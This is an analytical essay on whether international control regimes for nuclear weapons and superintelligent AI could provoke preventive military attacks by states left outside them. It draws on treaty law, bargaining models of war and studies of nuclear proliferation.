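# Preventive Military Responses to International Technology Control

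## Preventive action, binding regimes and states that do not consent

Governments have tried several times to place a dangerous technology under common rules. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and most countries now belong to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which states without nuclear arms promise not to acquire them. A control regime of this kind is a binding set of international rules, checks and penalties that limits who may develop or hold a technology. Its founders usually want to make war or disaster less likely. Nuclear strategists have long asked whether the attempt to create such a regime can cause the war it is meant to prevent, and people have recently begun to ask the same about artificial intelligence.

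The worry is that a state that has not agreed to a regime (the outsider) will use force before the group of states building it (the coalition) can put the controls into effect. The outsider's leaders may expect that once the inspections and supply cut-offs work, their country will be weaker than it is now or the coalition will attack it, and they may believe they can still fight on tolerable terms today. Any of these conditions may be absent. The leaders may not expect to lose much, or they may think a war would hurt them more than the regime would. The risk also depends a good deal on the kind of force, outsider and rule involved.

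### Prevention and pre-emption

Preventive action is force that a state uses to stop a shift in power it fears, when no attack is imminent. Its leaders think war may come in some years and would rather fight now, while their odds are better. Pre-emptive action is force that a state uses because its leaders believe the other side is about to attack and they want to strike first.

Politicians have confused "preemption" with "prevention" for decades. In 1966 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, promised "preemptive war" if Israel developed an atomic bomb. George W. Bush's administration used "preemption" to describe both its policy of striking hostile states that sought weapons of mass destruction and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both were talking about prevention, since neither expected an imminent attack.

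Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, though not a clear-cut one. Egyptian troops moved into the Sinai peninsula in mid-May. Nasser then demanded that UN peacekeepers leave, and on 22 May he announced that he would close the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Many Israeli leaders came to believe that an Arab attack was close, and on the morning of 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Historians broadly agree that Nasser neither wanted nor planned a war, but the attack still counts as pre-emptive because the term depends on what the attacker believed.

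Israel's motives make the 1967 war even harder to classify. Some Israeli leaders feared that Israel would gradually lose its ability to deter future attacks if it did nothing, which is a preventive motive. Some also thought, after two Egyptian reconnaissance flights, that Egypt was about to bomb the reactor at Dimona, where Israel was secretly developing nuclear weapons. Such a raid would have been preventive, so Israel was partly pre-empting a preventive strike it expected from Egypt. An outsider that expects a coalition to attack its laboratories is in a similar position. On balance, the 1967 war still counts as pre-emptive, though it was partly preventive.

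Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor Osirak in June 1981 was preventive, because no Iraqi attack was near. Israeli intelligence had estimated in 1979 that Iraq might test a crude nuclear device by 1985. The raid looks urgent because Prime Minister Menachem Begin had limited time to order it. Israeli planners expected the reactor to be running by July 1981, and bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout among Iraqi civilians. Begin also expected to lose that year's election to a party that would not order the raid. These pressures limited Israel's opportunity to strike and were not signs of an imminent Iraqi attack. Whether the raid even delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed.

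Control regimes create deadlines of this kind, such as the day inspections start or the day a supplier stops shipping. A state outside the regime that rushes to attack before such a date is still acting preventively.

### What makes a regime binding

Under international law, a state's treaty obligations depend on its consent. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 requires the parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith, but under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, even if the drafters intend to place a duty on an outside state, that state must accept the duty expressly and in writing. Article 38 leaves room for a treaty rule to become custom, which can bind states that never signed the treaty. But custom needs wide practice by states that regard the rule as law, and a state that objects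 while the custom is forming is generally not bound by it, so a coalition that wants to act quickly cannot count on custom to bind states that have not consented.

The UN Security Council is the exception, because all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions, including those they object to. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Council ordered Iraq to disarm. In 2004 it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision, so in practice the Council cannot bind any of them against their will. The veto is the main obstacle to using the Council to control a technology whose leading developers are great powers.

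A coalition can also put pressure on a state without its consent, by refusing to sell it a key component or by making inspections a condition of trade. A state outside the regime may therefore owe it nothing under Article 34 and still lose access to the technology. The state's generals would care more about the lost access than about the legal protection.

### Four ways of standing outside

The clearest outsiders to a regime are states that never joined it. Staying out is common and usually peaceful. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the NPT and built nuclear weapons, but none of them attacked anyone to stop the treaty.

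Other states join and then withdraw, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may leave only in the way the treaty allows or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The NPT has a withdrawal clause that requires three months' notice. Notice periods give the coalition time to talk but also, as a government considering withdrawal knows, time to prepare an attack.

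A state may also join under pressure. Article 52 of the Convention voids a treaty if its conclusion was "procured by the threat or use of force" in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Economic pressure does not obviously fall under this rule, and neither does force that the Charter permits. Iraq, for example, accepted disarmament in 1991 after a war that the Security Council had authorised. Consent given under such pressure can be valid and still be poor evidence of what the government will do once it recovers.

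A state can stop consenting to a treaty without leaving it, as Iran did in late 2026 after US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Its parliament was debating withdrawal from the NPT in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported one senior member's view. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the head of the parliament's national security committee, said that members would pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leadership decided on it. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) cited the remark from the Iranian news agency Fars. Until such a withdrawal, the treaty still bound Iran, and a coalition that counted signatures would have listed it as a member.

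### Force in two directions

In the central case, an outsider attacks the coalition to stop a regime from taking effect. Coalition members can also use force, by attacking a prohibited programme in an enforcement strike. The two are hard to separate in practice because the outsider's leaders watch how the coalition treats others. If they expect an enforcement strike sooner or later, they have much less reason to delay their own attack.

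Preventive military action can take forms other than bombing. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller describes how a state might attack a rival's AI development with missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination or coercive threats. The targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or fund them. An outsider could use the same methods against a coalition's factories or the systems it uses to monitor compliance. Two older methods are blockade, which stops a rival's shipping by force, and seizure of territory to secure a mine, an oilfield or a factory that a state expects to lose access to. Sanctions, export bans and ordinary spying are not force, so they fall outside the definition even when they do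 serious harm.

Mueller notes that the victim of a covert attack may not be able to show who was responsible, which weakens any threat of retaliation. An outsider that only wants to delay a regime might well choose sabotage over open war. Under the wide definition, the danger therefore includes small, deniable attacks that escalate, and a search of the historical record for declared wars alone would miss them.

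### The law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against another country's territory or political independence. The Security Council may still authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have argued since the Charter was adopted about whether a state must be attacked before it may defend itself.

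Those who think a state need not wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence usually appeal to an incident in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River and boarded the *Caroline*, an American steamer that rebels against British rule in Canada were using. They set it on fire and sent it over the falls. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. He added that the response must not be excessive. Lawyers now summarise the *Caroline* standard as necessity and proportionality.

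A preventive attack, unlike a pre-emptive one, almost by definition cannot meet that standard, because a danger years away leaves time to negotiate or to go to the Security Council. Israel's cabinet voted for the Osirak raid about eight months before the aircraft took off, so it had ample time to deliberate. The United States, Israel's closest ally, said the raid was not legitimate self-defence.

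The attacks on Iran have tested the rule again. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) makes the orthodox case against the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025, arguing that Iranian leaders' threats against Israel and speculative future dangers do not amount to an armed attack. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that no Iranian attack was imminent, even in the broadest sense of the word.

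The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, set out Washington's reply in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that the operation was part of an armed conflict already under way, in which the United States was defending itself and, at Israel's request, Israel. He did not rest the case on a right to prevent future threats, yet the document lists among the operation's objectives that Iran "will never have nuclear weapons", which is a preventive aim. Washington presumably still gives the rule against preventive force some weight, since it argued self-defence while pursuing prevention.

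How much weight is less clear. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen describe a gap between lawyers, who broadly agree that the February attack was illegal, and many governments, whose reactions were mild or even supportive. They suspect a deeper crisis in the international rule of law, though they allow that political sympathies and Iran's own unlawful conduct explain part of the gap. A reply, *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, agrees with the consensus that the attack clearly violated Article 2(4), and adds that Iran's retaliation against other states in the region was unlawful too. The two pieces largely agree on the legality of the attack but differ about what the governments' reactions mean. For an outsider, the practical lesson is grim either way, because the attack's illegality did not protect Iran.

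Neither an outsider that attacks because a regime will weaken it in five years nor a coalition that bombs a laboratory because of what it might produce in five years can claim self-defence. But the Security Council can act on a threat to the peace before anyone has broken the peace. A coalition could therefore, in principle, obtain lawful authority for a preventive strike, while an outsider without allies on the Council could not. The Council has seldom authorised large-scale force of any kind, and the arguments over Iraq in 2002 and 2003 showed how hard it is to assemble the votes for a preventive war.

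### Why AI raises the question now

Superintelligence would be AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If leaders believe that the first state to build it will gain an irreversible lead, they have reason both to want it controlled and to fear controls that leave a rival ahead. Mueller stresses that such beliefs matter more for stability than what the technology can do. Control is at least partly feasible because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make and which sit in large data centres. But it is limited because nobody has a test for dangerous AI systems equivalent to the one arms inspectors once used for Soviet missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that the inspectors used neutron measurements to tell a banned missile from a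 permitted one that looked identical.

Talks between the United States and China had produced no binding text on AI by early December 2026. In September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Just before the Shenzhen meeting, however, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to BigGo Finance's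 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), and those limits did not need China's consent.

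## Why an expected loss of power can lead a state to attack now

A state that expects to become weaker can use the strength it still has to bargain for a good settlement instead of attacking. Its rival has reason to agree to one, since war would harm both sides. Any account of preventive war therefore has to explain why the two sides do not reach that settlement.

### Why war is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon uses a small example to show why war is puzzling. Two parties can divide $100 in any way they agree on, or they can fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both do better with any split that leaves each of them at least $31. Because war causes losses on both sides, such bargains always exist, and even a state that would probably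 win should prefer to make its gains by treaty.

The result needs only modest assumptions: the parties can divide what they are fighting over, they do not enjoy gambling with their survival, and they accept that each side has some true chance of winning, even if they disagree about what it is. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why no less destructive bargain was available, as well as why the war was worth fighting for the government that started it.

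Fearon finds two good explanations for why states go to war when both would prefer a bargain. The first is that states have private information about their own strength and reasons to lie about it. In early 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies but could not use that knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a bare claim of strength and a detailed explanation would have revealed the war plan. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

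Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over a prize that states cannot divide, such as a throne or a holy site, are also commitment problems, even though they look like exceptions. Two states with equal chances of winning a war could toss a coin for the prize and avoid the deaths and expense of fighting. But the loser of the toss would still have its army and could refuse to give up the prize.

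Powell also thinks hidden information is a poor explanation for some wars. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but it became more willing to fight as its doubts cleared up. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. Clearer communication does not help much in a case like that, and it cannot by itself remove a commitment problem. A coalition may therefore fail to calm an outsider by explaining its good intentions.

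### How a promise fails

Suppose a rising state wants to avoid being attacked by a declining one while it is still weak, so it promises the declining state a generous share for good. Once the rising state is stronger, it will be able to demand more, and the declining state will have to give way because fighting will then be a worse option. Both governments can foresee this, and no higher authority can enforce the promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a costly war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

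A declining state may start a war even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack. Fearon argues that it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker. If Iraq had kept Kuwait in 1990 and gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. Fearon interprets the Gulf War as a war to prevent that.

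A declining state can have a reason to attack even if it does not think its rival is malicious and has no doubt about the rival's aims. A fairly moderate government that becomes stronger will still use some of its new strength in negotiations.

In 1914, German leaders feared losing power relative to Russia, whose military power was growing quickly. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked Germany or its ally Austria-Hungary, it could have pursued its interests in the Balkans more aggressively, and Austrian and German leaders thought this might break up the Austro-Hungarian empire. Russia could in principle have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The fear of Russian growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped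 at first that Russia would back down.

The same difficulty arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war with them. A government is in a similar position when a coalition asks it to give up a strategic technology. Later work by Fearon, which Powell extends, suggests that such demands need not lead to war if each concession shifts power only a little, and that the danger comes when a single concession shifts it a lot.

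### A simple model

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a power shift must be to cause a war. Each year, two states divide a prize worth 1. If the declining state fights now, it wins the whole prize for good with probability *p*. From next year on, its chance of winning drops to *p′* and stays there. War costs it *c* in the year it starts and every year after. Its leaders value a prize next year at δ times the same prize today, where δ is their discount factor.

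If the declining state fights now, it can expect *p* − *c* every year, and that whole stream is worth

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − δ).

If it waits, the rising state can concede at most the entire prize this year, which is worth 1. From next year on, the rising state will concede just enough to make fighting not worthwhile, which is *p′* − *c* a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(*p′* − *c*) / (1 − δ).

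The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives the condition for war:

*p* − δ*p′* > (1 − δ)(1 + *c*).

The left side grows with the loss of power. The right side measures, on the same scale, what the declining state gets by waiting a year: this year's prize and a year without the costs of war. The table shows two cases in which δ is 0.9, *c* is 0.1 and the declining state now has a 0.6 chance of winning.

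| Chance of winning from next year | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | War |
| 0.55 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 0.105 | 0.11 | Peace |

The war in the top row leaves both sides worse off than a permanent 60–40 split would. The prize is worth 10 over all the years to come, so that split would give the declining state 6 and the rising state 4. If war costs the rising state 0.1 a year, as it does the declining state, fighting leaves them with 3 and 5 respectively and destroys the remaining 2. But the declining state cannot rely on the split, because next year the rising state will be able to cut the declining state's share from 60 percent to 20 percent.

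The size and speed of the decline both matter. In this example, the declining state will attack if its chance of winning a war would fall below about 0.54 next year, a loss of just over five percentage points. Speed matters because the rising state has only one year to compensate the declining state in advance for what it will take later, and it cannot hand over more than the whole prize. If the same loss were spread over many years, the rising state could make a new concession each year and might well avoid a war.

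The cost of war has little effect here. Doubling *c* to 0.2 raises the right side only from 0.11 to 0.12, because a more destructive war makes both attacking now and waiting worse. A state that waits will later get only what it could win by fighting, minus the cost of that later war.

That result depends on who makes the offers in the later bargaining. In Fearon's model the rising state makes all the demands, whereas in Powell's the declining state makes the offers and so keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. With the numbers in the top row, Powell's version still ends in war, because fighting is worth slightly more to the declining state (5) than waiting (4.6). If war costs both sides twice as much, fighting is worth 4 and waiting 5.5, so there is peace. A costly war is thus a strong reason to wait for a state that will still have bargaining power after its decline, but a weak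 one for a state that expects to take whatever its rival offers.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down if power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together would save by not fighting. A rising state that sees the danger may therefore want to give up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, as a way to give those rivals less reason to attack.

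### Hidden programmes and the timing of an attack

In the model, power shifts by itself, as it might when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. If the other side can see an arms programme perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the programme. In the example above, a state whose programme would cut its rival's chances to 0.3 knows that the rival would attack in response. The state would get 3 from that war and 4 from living with a 60–40 split, so it does not arm and there is no war.

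When a rival cannot observe a state's programme, the state may try to finish it in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

With the same numbers, the rival might attack on little evidence. Suppose that it now has 60% of the prize and will keep that share unless the other state has a secret programme, in which case its share will drop to 20% next year. Waiting is worth 6 to the rival if there is no programme and 2.4 if there is one, while fighting now is worth 5. It does better to attack if it puts the chance of a secret programme above about 28%, so it may attack a state that is probably not arming. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq had largely abandoned years earlier.

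Debs and Monteiro therefore predict a danger of war only where states cannot watch each other arm. Governments usually negotiate control regimes in the open, so a state outside the coalition can see the controls coming and threaten war over them. If the coalition believes the threat, it may give up the regime to avoid war.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that develops nuclear weapons in two stages while a rival gets only occasional reports of its progress. The rival waits at first, because waiting puts off the costs of war and may reveal that the programme is stuck in its early stage and needs no attack yet. But waiting also gives the programme more time to succeed, so the rival attacks once success seems close.

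The rival may also strike by mistake. As time passes without reports, it grows more suspicious, because the programme has had longer to advance. It may eventually attack a programme that has never left the early stage.

The simple model gives a state no reason to wait, because its power is certain to fall next year. In Bas and Coe's model, the attacker doesn't know when its rival will get the weapon and loses nothing until then. A state outside a control regime may be in either position. If the regime will start to reduce its power on a fixed date, or will weaken its forces while it waits, waiting is much less attractive than it is for a state monitoring a rival's weapons program.

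Bas and Coe also find that the rival attacks sooner if the weapon would cause a larger shift in power or if war would bring smaller losses. They find that making the last stage of development much easier can lower a programme's chance of success, because the rival responds by striking earlier. Better monitoring generally makes mistaken wars less likely. Under some conditions it also makes the state more likely to get the weapon, because the rival holds off a little longer after each reassuring report.

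The record of nuclear programmes gives the timing prediction some support. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in Chicago Policy Review, summarises a study of 219 cases by Bas and Coe. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of the cases where intelligence agencies estimated that a programme was within four years of success, and in 1.9% of the others. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

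Still, about 94% of the near-success cases passed without an attack. The attacks are so few that how each one is classified matters. For example, Bas and Coe left out the 1993 and 1998 strikes on Iraq because they judged that the attackers meant to punish Iraq rather than to stop it from getting a bomb. They also mostly used American estimates as a proxy for what other potential attackers believed.

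A deal could stop the programme without a war. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that deals are most likely either early in a programme or when it seems close to success. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate attack, but it must also be more generous. A state that expects a generous offer later will turn down a modest one now and continue its programme, at the risk that its rival attacks by mistake.

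### Why declining states often do not fight

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), argued that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves, a judgement Fearon cites in his discussion of 1914. The two claims can be largely reconciled because Taylor considered only wars. A fear of decline may well have played a part in most of them, but many declines ended peacefully, as when the United States overtook Britain around 1900.

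Defenders of the model can reply that it predicts peace in most of these cases, because most declines are slow. States in decline can also look for allies or build up their own forces, which the model leaves out. The reply is fair but hard to disprove, because nobody can measure *p* and *p′* in real life, so a defender can always say afterwards that a peaceful decline was too gradual to count. Bas and Coe's test is more persuasive because it mostly uses estimates that intelligence agencies made at the time.

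Fearon credits Stephen Van Evera with the only earlier work that examined at length how broken promises lead to preventive war. Van Evera raised a different problem in *Causes of War* (1999), where he argued that the windows of opportunity leaders see are often smaller than they think or do not exist. The model would then be a poor guide to predicting wars from the real balance of forces, but preventive war would be no less likely, since leaders act on their own estimates. A government that believes its chances will fall to 0.3, when they will really fall to 0.55, will start a war it did not need. Better information can correct such exaggerated fears, even though it cannot make a rival's promises binding.

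Domestic politics and morality may also hold leaders back. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower considered a preventive war against it but never started one. In a letter that Powell quotes, he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely might drive the United States into war or dictatorship, and he asked whether "our duty to future generations" might require starting a war at the best moment.

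In the model, moral restraint could matter more than the general horror of war. A cost that a state would bear in any war hardly affects the choice between fighting now and later, as the example with the doubled cost showed, but a cost that falls only on the side that starts the war counts in full. In the case where the declining state's chances fall to 0.3, the left side of the condition exceeds the right by 0.22. If the state's leaders or voters object to attacking first so strongly that they count it as a loss of more than 0.22 a year, the state will keep the peace.

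Such scruples may not be a reliable restraint. In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), Levy disputed the view that democracies do not fight preventive wars.

Fear of losing power at home can also lead a government to war. Powell describes a country with two factions. The one in power expects that a victory would help it stay there, and its opponents cannot credibly promise to treat it well if it loses office. It may therefore choose to fight even though the country as a whole would do better to settle.

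## How a control regime can threaten the states outside it

A control regime can shift power between states, much as economic growth or an arms programme can. An outsider's leaders have a case for answering with force if they believe five things:

1. The regime will make their country weaker.
2. The loss will be large and fast.
3. The coalition cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.
4. Force used now would prevent it.
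5. The expected cost of using force is bearable.

A government that rejects any one of these beliefs has little reason to attack. The beliefs affect one another, since a government that fears for its survival will accept losses it would never accept over a trade dispute.

### How an outsider loses ground

A regime can hurt a state outside it just by freezing the existing ranking. The NPT, for example, limited recognition as a nuclear power to the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967. A cap on the training of AI models would have a similar effect, because today's leaders would keep their chips, models and engineers. A freeze harms a state that was catching up, because it loses its chance to draw level, but helps one that was falling further behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI arms control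 partly because it knows it is behind in AI models and hardware.

The coalition can also deny outsiders what they need to build the technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed a halt to superintelligence, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect projects in countries that refuse to join. But banks, hospitals and armies use the same chips, so cutting off the supply harms much more than an outsider's superintelligence project.

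Inspections can expose secrets, which matters most to a state that joined under pressure. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without learning enough to threaten the inspected country's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this argument to AI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They warn that inspectors might learn a country's algorithms, its training data and how its forces use AI, and could find military weaknesses from this.

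Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable for superintelligence because a government could keep the data centres that train it separate from its military computers. They concede that this separation would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

To enforce a ban with penalties, a coalition would have to locate other countries' data centres and plan how to disable them. The notes to one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort and state that force should stop once the threat is gone. Military leaders in a state outside the coalition would have to trust their rivals to judge when the threat was gone.

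Finally, the members may be best placed for a breakout, a rapid effort to acquire the prohibited technology. If the regime collapsed, they could restart work with the chips they had kept, while an outsider that had gone without chips for years would start far behind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips with built-in means of enforcing rules, discusses the worry that agreements relying on verification alone make sudden defection easier. The paper is concerned with the members' fear of one another, but an outsider would have the same fear and no inspectors of its own to reassure it.

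### The size and speed of the loss

A chip embargo probably works slowly, because chips a country already owns keep running for years. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the half-life of the West's control over the key inputs is between five and ten years. An outsider that believes those estimates has good reason to wait and build its own industry.

In his own chapter of the Kreps volume, Fearon argues more broadly that a nuclear-armed state can fall far behind in AI and still be safe from conquest. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To change that, a rival would need AI that let it destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons at once or stop practically all of them from reaching their targets. Nobody could test either plan in advance. The weaker state could respond with decoys,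 with bombs hidden beforehand near their targets or, as a colleague suggested to Fearon, with missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy could hunt them.

States without nuclear weapons have no such protection. They have more to fear from a hostile coalition than China or Russia does, but they are much less able to attack it.

Fearon's argument is about what AI could actually do, but a frightened government may not share his confidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree sharply about who is ahead. They add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

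A regime that halts superintelligence everywhere is partly reassuring to outside states because it takes away a capability that no state yet has and leaves their armies as strong as before. The loss is large mainly for a state that expected to win the race to superintelligence, or that also loses its supply of ordinary chips.

### Whether the coalition can bind itself

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is hard because the gains from dominance might be so large that penalties which look heavy today would seem trivial. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or the old ones come to enjoy power. Public promises would not help much, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly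 if the United States gained from it.

Rivals are easier to reassure if they doubt that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. They may also doubt that the United States is about to get such an advantage, or that it would use it to destroy them. Suppose a government would go to war only if it thought the danger to its survival was above 20 percent. If it gives each of these three steps an even chance, given the ones before it, the danger is 12.5 percent and it does not attack. If it is certain of the first two and still gives the third an even chance, the danger is 50 percent. To prevent an attack, Washington would then have to persuade it that the chance of the third is no more than 20 percent.

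MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that the United States and China could agree to share power before either knows who will win the race, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. But the winner would then have no reason to keep the agreement, which is the commitment problem.

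A coalition that also gives up superintelligence has a much easier promise to make than a leader that exempts itself from the rules, because the coalition never gains the dominance that worries Patell and Guest. It only has to convince outsiders that it will not use its embargoes, inspections and strike plans for other purposes, such as bringing down a government it dislikes. The prospect of losing allies, or of members leaving the regime in protest, might be enough to make this promise believable.

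### What force could achieve, and at what price

A state that wants to stop a control regime by force has no obvious target, whereas it could at least try to bomb the data centres of a rival's superintelligence project. The coalition would still have its export laws after an attack, and bombing its data centres would destroy machines that the regime already restricts. The outside state might do better to seize a chip factory, but the factory would soon need foreign parts and materials. Threatening war unless the coalition grants an exemption looks like the most plausible use of force against a regime, although the threat might unite a wavering coalition.

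Katzke and Futerman explain why rivals might consider the risk of attacking a US superintelligence project acceptable. The rivals could use cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would not risk a full nuclear war in reply. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game of an AI race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence that real states would accept the risk of retaliation, because players do not suffer the consequences.

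Mueller is more doubtful. He thinks great-power wars will remain the easiest to deter because the losses they would bring are so clear, and that China may prefer to let the Americans do the pioneering work and then make better use of the results. He accepts that desperate governments sometimes start disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, though they studied a race rather than a control regime.

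### The fear a regime removes

Even without a control regime, an outsider has reason to fear the state that is winning the race. A regime that binds that state too may make the outsider safer, even if the outsider loses something under it. This is the best argument against the idea that control provokes preventive war, and most of it comes from *The Manhattan Trap*.

Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting two assumptions of those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If both are true, rivals have reason to attack an American project before it succeeds.

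The United States could escape that danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide the project, which is unlikely to work for something so large. Or its rivals might think they could win themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to risk slowing down for safety. A country that avoided the danger and won the race could still lose control of the system. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to overthrow the country's democracy.

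Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended ranking clear.) If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, so a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back. Because the threshold can be this low, they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be sufficient.

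The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need 50 percent confidence in its rival. If it were above 10, racing would be the state's better choice whatever its rival did.

Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, a US government believes there is a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally terrible, so it builds. Holding back would look safer only if inspections brought its estimate of the chance of Chinese cheating below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman can fairly reply that building would also risk a war, so the government would need less confidence in China to hold back. But the example shows that their optimism depends heavily on the numbers in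 the table.

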